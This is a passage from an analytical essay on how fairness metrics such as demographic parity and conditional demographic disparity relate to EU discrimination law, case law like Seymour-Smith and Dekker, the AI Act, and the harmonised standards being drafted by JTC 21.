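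Some choices of condition can hide even a very large disparity. Suppose an employer conditions on which college applicants attended, and one college admits only women while the other admits only men. Women then make up 100% of both the accepted and the rejected applicants from the first college and 0% of both from the second, so CDD is zero even if the employer accepts 5% of the applicants from the women's college and 90% from the men's. Real proxies are rarely this perfect, but Grazioso and colleagues warn that conditioning on any proxy for a protected characteristic can mask a disparity. They compare choosing a condition to objective justification, because both require someone to decide which reasons for unequal results are acceptable.

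That comparison raises a problem with the burden of proof. Under the directives, the claimant shows a disadvantage and the employer must then justify it. If a court looked only at the conditional figure, the university's explanation would remove the gap before the university had to prove anything. Wachter and colleagues offer CDD as evidence for the claimant's first step, yet when they discuss Berkeley they treat the conditional figures as a possible justification. It would be safer to report the overall gap as well and let the university argue for its condition.

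They answer that courts should choose the conditions and the acceptable size of the gap, case by case. That respects the law but leaves developers guessing, since they have to test a system before anyone sues. At most, developers can compute several versions of the gap, with and without each plausible condition, and record their reasons for relying on any of them. For research, this is still better than choosing a metric at random, because it specifies what to count and directs the argument to a question that lawyers and employers can understand.

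The purpose of discrimination law might narrow the choice further. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (2025) contrasts two principles from American legal debate. Anti-classification forbids decision-makers from sorting people by protected characteristics, while anti-subordination holds that the law should dismantle hierarchies between groups, if necessary by considering those characteristics. Machine learning researchers have mostly followed anti-classification. In later work, Wachter and her co-authors argued that EU law pursues more than equal treatment, and that metrics should not take past inequality as a neutral starting point. Their argument favours demographic parity and CDD over metrics that compare error rates against historical records. It will not persuade anyone who thinks the law exists only to stop unequal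 treatment.

### What happened when researchers tried it on data

Koutsoviti Koumeri, Legast and colleagues (2023), in *Compatibility of Fairness Metrics with EU Non-Discrimination Laws*, examined how CDD behaves when developers train a model to satisfy demographic parity. They used three standard datasets: COMPAS records of defendants, census records that include income, and applications to American law schools. On each dataset, they trained models without a fairness constraint, then with increasingly strong constraints requiring more equal rates of favourable predictions.

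Their conditions were prior convictions for COMPAS, education for income, and grades for law school. They scored both measures as ratios from 0 to 1, where 1 means no disparity. The table compares the unconstrained model with the constrained model they judged the best compromise between fairness and accuracy.

| Dataset and characteristic | Demographic parity: unconstrained | Constrained | CDD: unconstrained | Constrained |
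|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, race | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| COMPAS, gender | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| Income, race | 0.39 | 0.73 | 0.07 | 0.49 |
| Income, gender | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.62 |
| Law school, race | 0.51 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Law school, gender | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.82 |

On COMPAS, the constraint made the overall rates more equal but worsened conditional demographic disparity (CDD). A model can equalise overall rates by treating people with the same number of convictions differently, which CDD detects. On the income data, both measures improved. Researchers therefore cannot assume that a method that improves demographic parity will also improve CDD.

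Few organisations would have a use for the fairer income model. Making it fairer reduced its accuracy from 80% to between 60% and 70%, while a model that predicted a low income for everybody would have been right 76% of the time.

Koutsoviti Koumeri and colleagues interpret the difference between the two scores as the part of a disparity that has an acceptable explanation. The size of that part depends entirely on the condition, which they acknowledge choosing arbitrarily because they had no legal or subject experts to consult. All the data are also American, so the experiment tests how the formulas behave, not how a European court would react.

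They also suggested that the draft AI Act include a margin for fairness metrics. If a developer stayed within the margin, a claimant would have to prove discrimination. Outside it, the law would presume discrimination. Developers would know what to aim for, and victims of the worst systems would have an easier case. But the number would then affect who wins, which goes well beyond the descriptive role that Wachter and colleagues intended. Legislators would also have to fix the conditions, or companies would pick favourable ones. The EU did not adopt the idea. As Grazioso and colleagues note, neither the Act nor its 2026 amendment specifies how to measure bias.

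### A formal model of British law

Lawyers can also try to translate the whole legal test, not just the comparison between groups. Sargeant and Magnusson (2024), in *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems*, did this for the United Kingdom, whose discrimination law developed alongside the EU's and remains broadly similar. They organise the law into four questions: what it prohibits, what it allows, how a decision-maker becomes liable, and what can excuse them. They argue that most fairness metrics deal with only part of the first question.

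Unequal outcomes are a poor guide to whether a decision is unlawful discrimination. A lender that rejects people for owning an Android phone may be unfair to poorer applicants, but income is not a protected characteristic in Britain. An insurer that charged one sex more could discriminate directly even if its risk estimates were perfectly accurate.

Sargeant and Magnusson propose their own metric, *conditional estimation parity*. It concerns whether a model's estimation error, the distance between the probability it predicts and the true probability, affects groups differently. This fits the law, which tolerates many genuine differences between people. However, nobody can observe the true probability that a borrower will default, and Sargeant and Magnusson themselves treat the process that generates the data as a theoretical construct. Their four questions come from statute and court decisions,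 but the metric is their own answer to them, and another lawyer could accept the questions and still prefer CDD.

### Moving the duty into design

These proposals would help most if developers had to use them before a system rejected anyone. Deck, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Implications of the AI Act for Non-Discrimination Law and Algorithmic Fairness*, argue that the AI Act could make this happen. In their view, discrimination law has authority but is usually enforced after the harm, by individual claimants who may not know that software disadvantaged them. Fairness researchers can intervene while a system is in development, but they depend on companies choosing to listen.

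The Act requires providers to look for biases, including those likely to lead to discrimination prohibited by EU law. A developer who wants to comply therefore has to consider at the design stage whether a system is likely to discriminate unlawfully, a question that judges normally answer years later. Deck and colleagues hope this will solve the enforcement problems of both fields.

Deck and colleagues do not think the Act answers the question, because it contains no clear standard for when unequal treatment is unacceptable. It relies on existing discrimination law, which somebody has to "translate" into technical requirements, and they want democratically legitimate institutions to guide that work. Because hiring and criminal sentencing raise different concerns, they recommend matching metrics to legal ideas of discrimination in each context instead of using a single metric everywhere. Kgomosotho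 (2025), in *Analysing the EU Ai Act's Treatment of Algorithmic Discrimination*, sees the Act as a supporting framework for existing discrimination law, because it takes a technical approach focused on bias instead of discrimination.

Even with an agreed metric, whether a tool passes can depend on the number of applicants. Deck and colleagues imagine a rule that men and women must have equal hiring rates, which a regulator checks with a standard significance test. Suppose a tool selects 50% of men and 40% of women in the long run. With 1,000 applicants of each sex, a test at the usual 5% level would almost always detect the difference. With 50 of each, the test would miss the difference about five times in six, so a small employer could pass simply because it had few applicants.

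The number of people accepted also affects the test. In one of their examples, 1,800 men and 200 women apply for jobs. If the employer accepts 780 people instead of 980, the chance of missing a violation falls by six percentage points, even though the gap between the groups is the same. They conclude that developers need guidance on which metric and test to use, and on how often the test may be wrong. Their short paper contains no trial with regulators or companies, but the statistical problem would arise under any rule that set a threshold.

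### Checklists and frameworks since 2025

More recent work tries to turn the AI Act's duties into tasks an engineer or auditor can carry out. *Towards Systematic Specification and Verification of Fairness Requirements* (2025), a position paper on software engineering, shows why this is needed. It argues that a usable requirement must state which notion of fairness a system should meet, but finds it unclear which aspects of fairness such a requirement has to cover.

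Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, offer one of the most detailed mappings from the Act's duties to specific checks. They group the duties under eleven headings, break each into smaller requirements, and attach checks to them. Under fairness, an assessor checks whether any groups are missing from the data, whether sampling is balanced, and whether the provider applied fairness metrics across protected groups. The assessor also checks for accessibility and the involvement of affected people.

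The mapping specifies no metric or threshold, so a provider could pass with demographic parity, equalised odds or any other metric in a standard software toolkit. Its fairness heading comes from non-binding ethics guidelines that an EU expert group wrote before the Act, and it cites an audit manual from ISACA, a professional association of IT auditors, as the source for the metrics check. Buscemi and colleagues say their breakdown is not a definitive reading of the law, but it does give auditors a common list of evidence to ask for. Their case study is a weak test of the fairness checks because it involves software that detects cyberattacks in vehicles by analysing network traffic.

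*An Artificial Intelligence Value at Risk Approach* (2025) names metrics for bias in its recruitment example. It compares selection rates by age and nationality, but for gender it uses average odds difference, which averages the gaps in true and false positive rates. A tool that shortlisted far fewer women than men could pass the gender check if its error rates were equal. EU law gives no reason for this split, since its definitions of indirect discrimination by age and by sex are nearly identical. The choice of metrics comes from the framework, even though the exercise is about compliance with the AI Act.

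Grazioso and colleagues are more cautious and do not propose to automate the legal assessment. They extend conditional demographic parity to decisions with more than two outcomes, such as credit tiers, and to groups defined by several characteristics at once, and they provide formulas and open-source software for these cases. They want the evidence to describe the decision people actually received, because collapsing five credit tiers into "good" and "bad" can hide who ended up in the lowest one. Such evidence is close to what Wachter and colleagues asked computer scientists to provide, and it is useful whichever condition or threshold a court later adopts.

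Hiring systems often combine products from several companies, which makes it riskier to let each company choose its own fairness metric. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) describes a CV reader that ignores protected characteristics, a ranking program that aims for demographic parity, and an employer who sets the final cutoff by a different rule. Each company can show that its own part satisfies some fairness measure even though the complete system discriminates. The employer is legally responsible but often cannot inspect how the suppliers tested their parts. The paper recommends that auditors and employers test the combined system, because that test at least measures the decision an applicant could challenge in court.

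## The case that the law gives no target value

Suppose an auditor tests a complete hiring system and finds that it shortlists 40% of the men who apply and 32% of the women. The auditor then has to say whether a gap of eight percentage points is lawful and, if it isn't, how small it would have to be. Weerts and colleagues expect anyone who asks a lawyer this to be disappointed, because the answer will mostly be some version of "it depends".

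They conclude that compliance with EU discrimination law cannot be reduced to a single metric or threshold. They based this on how the Court of Justice, given its earlier judgments, might treat familiar examples of unfair software, such as a CV-reading tool that Amazon developed.

Part of the explanation is how questions reach the Court of Justice. A rejected applicant cannot sue there. Instead, a national court asks the Court what EU law means, then applies the answer to the facts. The judges who interpret the law for the whole EU therefore often leave national courts to rule on a particular gap.

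### Where judges use their discretion

The size of a gap matters only if the case falls within the scope of the law. Sex discrimination in recruitment plainly does, but the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, over which the government resigned in 2021, was less clear. The tax administration had scored benefits applicants with a model that used Dutch citizenship as a risk factor, and the directives do not list nationality as a protected characteristic. Weerts and colleagues recount that the Dutch data protection authority instead found discrimination through the GDPR's fairness principle and the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, whose list of characteristics is open-ended.

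Combinations of characteristics are harder still. In *Parris*, the Court held that a claimant who could not prove discrimination by age or by sexual orientation separately could not establish discrimination by the two combined. Researchers who tested commercial face analysis software found the highest error rates among darker-skinned women, a group defined by two characteristics. An auditor who reports such a gap may be describing a harm that the Court has not yet explicitly recognised.

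The judge must also choose a comparator, the people with whom the claimant is compared. When an employer bans religious dress, the judge could compare religious employees with non-religious ones. Many religious employees can comply without difficulty, so the rule looks neutral. If the judge instead compares employees whose religion requires certain clothing with everyone else, the rule harms only the first group. Critics of the Court's headscarf decisions say it should have treated such bans as direct discrimination. Eleanor Sharpston, a former Advocate General (one of the Court's legal advisers), called this kind of neutrality "false neutrality". In choosing a comparator, the judge decides what A, the group label in fairness metrics, stands for. A developer needs that label for each person before calculating any of those metrics.

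The next decision concerns the link between a rule and the protected characteristic. In *Dekker*, the Court ruled that unfavourable treatment because of pregnancy was direct sex discrimination, since pregnancy and sex are inextricably linked. In *Jyske Finans*, a credit institution had required an extra identity check from an EU citizen born outside the EU. The Court found no direct discrimination because it did not consider country of birth inseparable from ethnic origin.

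The Court has not said how strongly a proxy must correlate with a protected characteristic to count as the characteristic itself. A developer might try to infer a cutoff from the two cases, because pregnancy singles out women, while people born outside the EU have many ethnic origins. The headscarf cases would not easily fit such a cutoff, because there too the rule harmed a well-defined religious group.

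Amazon's recruiting tool marked down CVs that mentioned a women's chess team or a women's college. Amazon says it never used the tool. If an employer did use a similar one, a judge could follow *Dekker* and find direct discrimination, since attending a women's college is hard to separate from being a woman. Alternatively, the judge could treat the words as neutral criteria that happened to disadvantage women. The employer could offer an objective justification only in the second case, even though the gap in shortlisting rates would be the same in both.

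For indirect discrimination, the claimant must show a "particular disadvantage". *Kalliri* concerned a rule that police recruits had to be at least 1.70 metres tall. The Court found that the rule disadvantaged "far more women than men", which was enough for a prima facie case, but it did not say how large the difference had to be.

*YS v NK* suggests that the direction of a gap can matter as well as its size. An austerity measure had cut certain large pensions from the 1990s, and a claimant argued that it put older men at a particular disadvantage. Advocate General Juliane Kokott rejected the argument, reasoning that if the cut affected more men, that was because men still earned more on average and held more management posts. She added that the measure did not worsen the economic inequality between the sexes, so it would need less justification even if it counted as indirect discrimination.

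Weerts and colleagues draw a general principle from Advocate General Kokott's reasoning, that indirect discrimination should cover only imbalances that reinforce inequality without justification. Suppose the auditor's hiring system had favoured women by eight points in an occupation where men hold most of the senior posts. Under demographic parity, that gap is exactly as bad as the original one. On Kokott's reasoning, the men would have a weaker claim. This guidance would be very useful if the Court followed it reliably, but an Advocate General's opinion does not bind the judges, and Weerts and her co-authors acknowledge that critics find the Court inconsistent on this point.

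At the last stage, justification, an employer with a tool like Amazon's could argue that the tool predicts accurately on test data. One scholar whom Weerts and colleagues cite expects most indirect discrimination by machine learning to be justified on such grounds. Weerts and colleagues are more sceptical, because accuracy on records that reflect past bias is poor evidence that the tool finds good employees. The accuracy may also fall once the employer uses the tool on different applicants, and a claimant without access to the data cannot check it.

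In the childcare case, the data protection authority considered what alternatives the tax administration had. Nationality alone could not show whether somebody qualified for the benefit, because many foreign residents qualified too. The administration could have used a factor that also took account of residence permits and municipal registration. Developers can apply this kind of test without a target value by looking for an input that serves the same purpose and disadvantages fewer people.

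### The percentages in Seymour-Smith

One of the Court's judgments, *Seymour-Smith*, does contain percentages. The case concerned a British rule that employees needed two years in a job before they could obtain compensation for dismissal. In the workforce, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met this condition. The Court considered that, at first sight, these figures did not show that a "considerably smaller percentage" of women than men met it.

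The difference is 8.5 percentage points, slightly more than in the auditor's hiring system. It is tempting to conclude that eight points must be acceptable. But there are at least three ways to describe the figures:

$$77.4 - 68.9 = 8.5 \text{ points}, \qquad \frac{68.9}{77.4} \approx 0.89, \qquad \frac{100-68.9}{100-77.4} = \frac{31.1}{22.6} \approx 1.38$$

Women met the condition 0.89 times as often as men, a difference that sounds modest and would pass the American four-fifths rule. But they failed it 1.38 times as often, which sounds much worse, and those who failed had no protection. In a workforce with equal numbers of men and women, women would have been 58% of those the rule excluded and 47% of those it protected. That is a disparity even under negative dominance, the stricter of the two tests that Wachter and her co-authors found in the case law.

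The Court's wording suggests it was comparing success rates, but that still leaves a choice between their difference and their ratio. The choice matters when somebody applies the result to a different setting. Most people in *Seymour-Smith* met the condition, whereas most applicants for a popular job are rejected. The last three rows below are invented examples in which an employer shortlists 10% of the men.

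| | Men | Women | Gap in points | Success ratio | Failure ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Seymour-Smith* | 77.4% | 68.9% | 8.5 | 0.89 | 1.38 |
| Hiring, same gap | 10% | 1.5% | 8.5 | 0.15 | 1.09 |
| Hiring, same success ratio | 10% | 8.9% | 1.1 | 0.89 | 1.01 |
| Hiring, no women shortlisted | 10% | 0% | 10 | 0 | 1.11 |

An employer who treated 8.5 points as the permitted gap could shortlist men more than six times as often as women. One who used 1.38 as the permitted failure ratio could leave every woman off the shortlist. The success ratio gives a more sensible result here, but the passage that Weerts and colleagues quote does not make 0.89 a limit, and the Court did not say what ratio would have changed its decision.

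The Court has not applied the figures as a benchmark since. According to Weerts and colleagues, it does not use statistics consistently and often leaves its thresholds implicit. A developer can learn from *Kalliri* and *Seymour-Smith* that "far more" is enough and that 8.5 points was apparently too little for one rule about dismissal. The disparities that many hiring tools produce will fall between the two.

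### The values behind the metrics

Weerts and colleagues argue that choosing a fairness metric already involves taking a moral position. If so, even when judges cannot supply a number, a developer cannot choose a metric on purely technical grounds and defend it later. They draw on the legal scholar Peter Westen's argument that equality has no content until somebody specifies which similarities between people matter. Every fairness metric requires something to be equal, and each reflects a different view of which similarities matter.

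Their account covers two families of metrics besides those that compare groups. *Counterfactual fairness* requires that a prediction about a person would have been the same if that person had belonged to another group. To test it, a developer needs a model of what causes what. *Individual fairness* requires similar treatment for similar people, so the developer must first choose a way to measure similarity.

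| Metric | What must be equal | What the choice assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Rate of favourable decisions | Recorded outcomes should not determine who deserves the benefit |
| Equalised odds | Error rates | Recorded outcomes can justify unequal rates |
| Calibration | What a given score means | Scores should be equally reliable for each group, whoever benefits |
| Counterfactual fairness | The prediction after a change of group | Effects of group membership should not influence the result |
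| Individual fairness | Treatment of similar people | Whatever the measure of similarity assumes |

A developer may choose demographic parity for a factual reason, that the records are wrong, or for a moral one, that the records are right but reflect past injustice the employer does not want to repeat. The formula is the same in both cases, although better data might fix the first problem but could not fix the second. For decisions that hand out a benefit, Weerts and colleagues describe the assumption behind equalised odds as acceptance of the status quo.

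The methods that developers use to satisfy a metric also rest on assumptions. One early technique changes the training labels of borderline applicants, on the theory, which can at least be tested, that discrimination is most likely to affect people close to the cutoff. Many newer methods just optimise a model until it meets the constraint. Weerts and colleagues object that the result need not correspond to any recognisable hiring policy or address the cause of the bias.

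They find that the law gives no target value either. Judges also have to decide which people are similar, and the Court has never set out the framework it uses. Discrimination law serves several purposes, including recognising historical injustice, distributing jobs and protecting dignity, and these sometimes require different kinds of equality. Researchers who turn to the law for a neutral alternative to a contested moral choice will therefore face another contested choice.

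They advise practitioners to ask why a particular distribution of benefits and burdens is right in its setting and who should bear the burden of inequality, rather than what value a metric should have. They mostly raise questions for regulators, such as what a provider must do about bias and when it has done enough. They also warn lawyers not to idealise what technical fixes can achieve.

This is good advice for designing a study, but a developer with a release date will find it hard to follow in time. For the hiring system, it would mean writing down why men and women succeed at different rates, which of those reasons the employer is willing to defend, and what it would take to remove the others. A court could learn more from that document than from the figure alone, but the developer would still not know whether a gap of eight points was lawful.

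### Decisions about algorithms

Weerts and her co-authors had few decisions about software to draw on in 2023. One was an interim judgment from the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, the Dutch equality body, about a student whose university used face recognition to prevent cheating in online exams. The software often failed to recognise the student, apparently because of the student's dark skin. The Institute accepted this experience, together with published research on face recognition, as prima facie evidence of indirect discrimination. It did not require an error rate for the software itself. The university could still try to prove that it had not broken the law.

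The same Institute went further on 18 February 2025, when it found that Meta had indirectly discriminated against Facebook users by gender in displaying job advertisements. The evidence came from the campaign group Global Witness, which posted real vacancies on Facebook in several countries during 2022 and 2023. According to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*, men made up 90.9% of the audience for jobs such as mechanic, and women made up 78.6% of the audience for those such as preschool teacher. If equal numbers of men and women could have seen the advertisements, men were about ten times as likely as women to see the first kind, and women were nearly four times as likely as men to see the second.

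These figures established a presumption of discrimination, which Meta failed to rebut. According to *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in ...*, a summary by the complainants' law firm, Prakken d'Oliveira, the Institute held that Meta had a duty of care to investigate how far its algorithm promoted stereotypes, to monitor it, and to take measures to neutralise the effect. Neither Prakken d'Oliveira nor MediaLaws reports that the Institute named a fairness metric or a threshold, and it hardly needed one with disparities this large.

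The decision is still informative for anyone who designs such a system. Meta's algorithm learns from what users click. Suppose its engineers had tested it for equalised odds, with a click as the "true" outcome. If more men than women click on advertisements for mechanics, the system could show these advertisements mostly to men and still pass. The Institute objected to this kind of stereotyping, so its reasoning counts against a metric that takes clicks as the truth. But it did not say which metric Meta should use instead, or what a neutral audience would be. Such an audience could be half men and half women, or it could match the proportions among Facebook's users or among qualified mechanics.

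France's equality body, the Défenseur des droits, reached a similar conclusion on 10 October 2025, after Global Witness and two French women's groups complained. It ruled that Meta's system treats users differently because of their gender and called this indirect discrimination. Meta rejected the ruling (Reuters, *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm*, 2025). Different treatment because of gender sounds more like the definition of direct discrimination. The label may be correct under French law, but it shows that the boundary between direct and indirect discrimination in *Dekker* and *Jyske Finans* is no clearer for software.

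Two other decisions did not depend on measuring a gap precisely. In 2023 the Dutch Institute considered Breeze, a dating app whose makers suspected that their algorithm disadvantaged dark-skinned users. *Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps and the Dutch Breeze case* (de Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025) explains that the Institute found the suspicion justified and decided that Breeze therefore had to prevent the discrimination. In Finland, the National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal ordered a financial company to stop using a credit-scoring method that relied on place of residence, age and gender. The Tribunal objected to the inputs, so a better score on a fairness metric would not obviously have helped the company.

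The Court of Justice has so far approached scoring systems mainly through data protection law. Xenidis (2025), in *Legal Protection Against Algorithmic Discrimination in Europe*, a Council of Europe report, describes a woman in Austria who was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract because of an automated credit score. The Court decided that she had a right to an explanation of how the company had used her data. It suggested that it might be enough to tell her how much different data would have changed the result. Such an explanation could help a claimant construct a hypothetical comparator, for example by showing that a man with the same finances would have got the contract. It would not establish how large a difference between men and women as groups the law permits.

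A French case may force the Court of Justice to deal with discrimination more directly. The country's family benefits agency, CNAF, gives each recipient a risk score and uses the scores to choose whom to investigate. Fifteen organisations challenged the system before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, and asked it to refer questions to the Court of Justice. By January 2026 there were 25 organisations, according to EDRi's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026). If the Court answers, it will have to apply direct and indirect discrimination to a statistical model, but it could do so without naming a metric, as the equality bodies have.

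### Whether case law can add up to guidance

One reply to Weerts and her co-authors is that "it depends" describes any young area of law, and that judges will gradually make the answer more definite. Their paper contains some support for this. Suppose a developer finds two ways to close the gap in the hiring system. The first raises the shortlisting rate for women from 32% to 40%, and the second lowers the rate for men from 40% to 32%. Both satisfy demographic parity equally.

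In *Cresco*, a private employer had followed a discriminatory law on religious holidays that gave a benefit to only some workers. The Court of Justice of the EU ruled that the employer could not restore equality by taking the benefit away and had to extend it to the other workers. In *Milkova*, the Court stated the principle more generally. Until new measures restore equal treatment, people in the disadvantaged group should get the same advantages as those in the favoured one. A researcher can turn this into a design rule by preferring methods that make the disadvantaged group better off. Weerts and colleagues point out that some fairness algorithms instead make the favoured group worse off.

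The rule is harder to apply when the employer cannot give the benefit to everybody, as it could in *Cresco*. An employer can shortlist more women if interviews are cheap, but if there are only 50 places, every additional woman displaces a man. The rule also specifies only how to correct a disparity that already counts as discrimination, whereas the developer wanted a number for deciding when a disparity counts.

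*Cresco*, *Dekker* and the Dutch decision on Meta give guidance on acceptable reasons and methods. Under that guidance, developers should level up, avoid proxies as close as pregnancy is to sex, and monitor systems that learn from stereotyped behaviour. I see no sign that these cases are converging on a percentage.

Cases also arrive slowly because few people learn that software has disadvantaged them and, as Xenidis reports, some national courts demand a lot of evidence before they shift the burden of proof. Equality bodies may bring cases faster. Some can go to court without an identified victim, and EU directives required member states to strengthen these bodies by June 2026, including their capacity to assess automated systems. Global Witness brought both complaints about Meta, using an experiment that an individual jobseeker could not easily have run.

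### Whether vagueness protects people

Another reply accepts that the law is vague and defends it on that ground. A fixed number tells companies what to avoid, and it also tells them what they can get away with. Suppose the law permitted a gap of up to five points by sex and five by ethnic origin, and a tool produced these shortlisting rates for equal numbers of men and women, a tenth of each from an ethnic minority:

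| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | 50% | 50% |
| Minority | 60% | 40% |

The overall shortlisting rate is 51% for men and 49% for women, and 50% for people of both majority and minority origin. The tool passes easily, yet a minority woman is ten percentage points less likely to make the shortlist than a majority woman and twenty less likely than a minority man. A judge applying an open-ended definition could at least consider her complaint.

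In *Tuning EU equality law to algorithmic discrimination*, Xenidis (2021) argues in detail for using this flexibility. The EU's gender directives already mention "multiple discrimination", which judges could develop to cover people like the minority woman. Judges could also interpret characteristics such as ethnic origin as markers of social disadvantage instead of fixed traits, so that the law covers more proxies. The Charter forbids discrimination on any ground "such as" those it lists, so it could cover groups that nobody thought to protect until an algorithm began sorting people in a new way.

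All of this describes what judges could do, but in *Parris*, which concerned a directive with a closed list of characteristics, they declined to recognise discrimination based on a combination of two of them. Vagueness can also help the defendant. In the later report, Xenidis doubts that open-ended justification suits opaque AI systems, because a contextual assessment requires facts that the company holds and the claimant lacks. The two positions are consistent because EU law on indirect discrimination has both a broad definition, which lets more people bring claims, and a broad range of excuses, which gives companies more ways to defeat those claims.

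The law could also use a number as a trigger instead of a limit. If it required an explanation for any gap above five points but did not excuse smaller gaps, developers would have something to measure against and the minority woman could still sue. This would not be the kind of target value many researchers want, because a system could meet it and still be unlawful.

### The proposal to accept a considered trade-off

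In *Fair-Enough AI*, Bambauer and Zarsky (2025) argue that lawmakers demand accuracy, privacy and freedom from bias without ranking them, and then criticise whichever of these a developer sacrifices. They call this combination abdication and ad hoc criticism. Their opening example is a court system choosing among three tools that predict whether defendants will be dangerous if released before trial. The first is fairly accurate but more likely to overstate the risk for black and male defendants. The second has no such bias but makes slightly more errors about everyone. The third is accurate and unbiased but needs more sensitive personal data. None of the official frameworks they examined specifies which tool the court system should buy.

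Bambauer and Zarsky find the problem even in official examples. The White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* cites a lender that charged more to applicants from a historically black university as an example of discrimination. The study behind the example used three fictional borrowers who differed only in where they had studied: Howard University, New Mexico State University or New York University. Bambauer and Zarsky ask whether the lender would still be discriminating if graduates of the mostly white University of Idaho paid the same as graduates of Howard, and whether it matters if black borrowers default less often than white borrowers on the same terms. The *Blueprint* answers neither question, so a lender could not use the example to check its own model.

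They propose that where no statute, regulation or precedent sets the priority, almost any conscientious and well-considered trade-off should count as "fair enough", provided the system is not needlessly deficient in any respect. They contrast unavoidable trade-offs with a medical algorithm that used past healthcare spending as a measure of need. Black patients had received less care for the same illnesses, so the algorithm underestimated how ill they were. A better measure of illness could reduce the bias without making the system worse in other ways, so the original design was not fair enough.

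They would also have developers ask whether to rank people at all, a question few fairness metrics would prompt. If an employer's data barely separate good applicants from bad ones, a lottery may be more defensible than a precise-looking score.

In practice, Bambauer and Zarsky's approach is close to what Weerts and colleagues recommend, since both want developers to make their choices deliberately and be able to explain them. But Bambauer and Zarsky want the explanation to be sufficient when the law sets no priority, while Weerts and colleagues treat it as a way to approach a legal question that a judge may later answer differently.

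Under current EU discrimination law, careful deliberation is no defence to direct discrimination, and an employer accused of indirect discrimination must still show that the practice is objectively justified. The ban on needless deficiencies is much closer to existing law, because it resembles the requirement to use a less discriminatory alternative where one would achieve the same aim. A developer who compared several models and kept the results would have useful evidence about whether such an alternative existed.

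The proposal also lets a firm choose the trade-off that suits its business and write a thoughtful justification afterwards. An outsider would struggle to distinguish this from real deliberation. The risk would be smaller if firms had to record the options and their reasons before they saw which model was most profitable, and if an independent party could inspect the record. The standard is reasonable as it stands for a researcher who only needs to justify a choice of metric in a published study, because reviewers can examine the reasons and other researchers can repeat the work with a different metric.

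## The case that standards bodies should not settle what fairness means

Judges have not given developers a number, so one is most likely to appear in a harmonised standard under the AI Act. Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, drafts these standards. A number from JTC 21 would give researchers much of the common ground they have hoped for, but several scholars of technology law think it would be a mistake.

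Critics of letting standards bodies define fairness have three objections, which people often treat as one. The first is that private bodies have no authority to choose among values for everybody. The second is that the experts on the committee know too little about fundamental rights, and that too many of them work for companies that will have to follow the standards. The third is that a fixed standard, even if the right people wrote it, would end an argument about fairness that ought to continue. Each objection needs a different remedy. Adding equality lawyers to the committee might fix a lack of expertise, but it would not satisfy someone who thinks no committee should make the choice.

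### Whose choice it is

Since 1985 the EU has left the technical details of product law to harmonised standards. A committee of engineers can sensibly decide how well a material must resist fire. But Gornet and Maxwell (2024), in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, point out that the AI Act is the first law to use this method to protect fundamental rights. They think lawmakers and judges should choose between fairness formulas, such as those in the COMPAS dispute.

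Their other example is face recognition, for which the US standards institute, NIST, has described several "equity measures". Some compare the error rates of the groups on which a system does best and worst, while others use the average across groups. Suppose two systems wrongly reject people from four groups at these invented rates:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 | Average | Worst divided by best |
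|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System X | 1% | 1% | 1% | 9% | 3% | 9 |
| System Y | 3% | 3% | 3% | 3% | 3% | 1 |

The average doesn't show that system X fails one group badly. The ratio does, but it can be unstable when errors are rare. If a system makes one error in 10,000 attempts for its best group and three in 10,000 for its worst, the ratio is 3, and one more error in the best group halves it to 1.5.

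The committee would also have to decide which kind of error to compare. A false match can lead the police to arrest the wrong person, while a false non-match, like those in the Dutch exam case, can lock people out of a service. Engineers can explain how each error arises, but their training does not qualify them to decide which one society should worry about more.

A standards body's choice of what fairness means would carry legal weight. In *James Elliott* (2016), the Court of Justice held that harmonised standards form part of EU law, although private associations write them. The European Parliament and the member states have no veto. They can object formally once the Commission has cited a standard in the Official Journal, but the Commission then decides whether to keep the citation.

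The European Commission is therefore the main democratic check, and it does more than Gornet and Maxwell expected. They doubted that it had the staff to examine standards thoroughly. In February 2026, it told the European Ombudsman that seven of its officials were registered as observers on JTC 21 and that about a dozen had reviewed every draft a year earlier. It had also rejected an existing international standard on quality management because the standard's concept of risk differed from the Act's.

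But the Commission also told the Ombudsman that it may not interfere with a standard's technical content, provided the standard complies with the law and the drafters followed proper procedure. The Act does not define bias, so many metrics could comply with it. If JTC 21 treats the choice of metric as a technical matter, nobody with political responsibility has to make that choice.

Under the Commission's review criteria, a standard should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, have reproducible tests, and avoid interpreting the legal requirements. It is hard to see how a committee could write a fairness standard that both rules out arbitrary choices and avoids interpreting the law. Naming a metric and a threshold interprets the law, but leaving them open gives each provider an arbitrary choice.

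### Who sits on the committee

Anyone may apply to join a national standards body, for a fee that their employer usually pays. The national bodies appoint experts to the European working groups, and only the national bodies vote on the finished standard. In practice, people need an employer or funder who will pay for months of meetings to take part.

For the doctoral thesis *From trustworthy AI to technical standards*, Gornet (2025) interviewed experts from JTC 21 about this work. Those from large companies tended to work in teams, while academics and people from civil society struggled to find the time and money for it and were often frustrated. The Act's emphasis on ethics and fundamental rights confused many of the technical specialists, who were also under pressure to finish on time. Gornet concludes that large multinationals are over-represented in the European standards bodies and have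 significant influence there.

The Commission, by contrast, cites a questionnaire that JTC 21's own inclusiveness group launched in March 2025, in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the committee's experts. However, the results are on a platform that requires a login, and the Commission holds no official figures. The platform records which national body appointed each expert, but not who employs them. "Independents" could include consultants with corporate clients.

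Both accounts may be right, because head count is a poor measure of influence. A company with five experts can follow and comment on five drafts at once, while a lone academic has to choose one.

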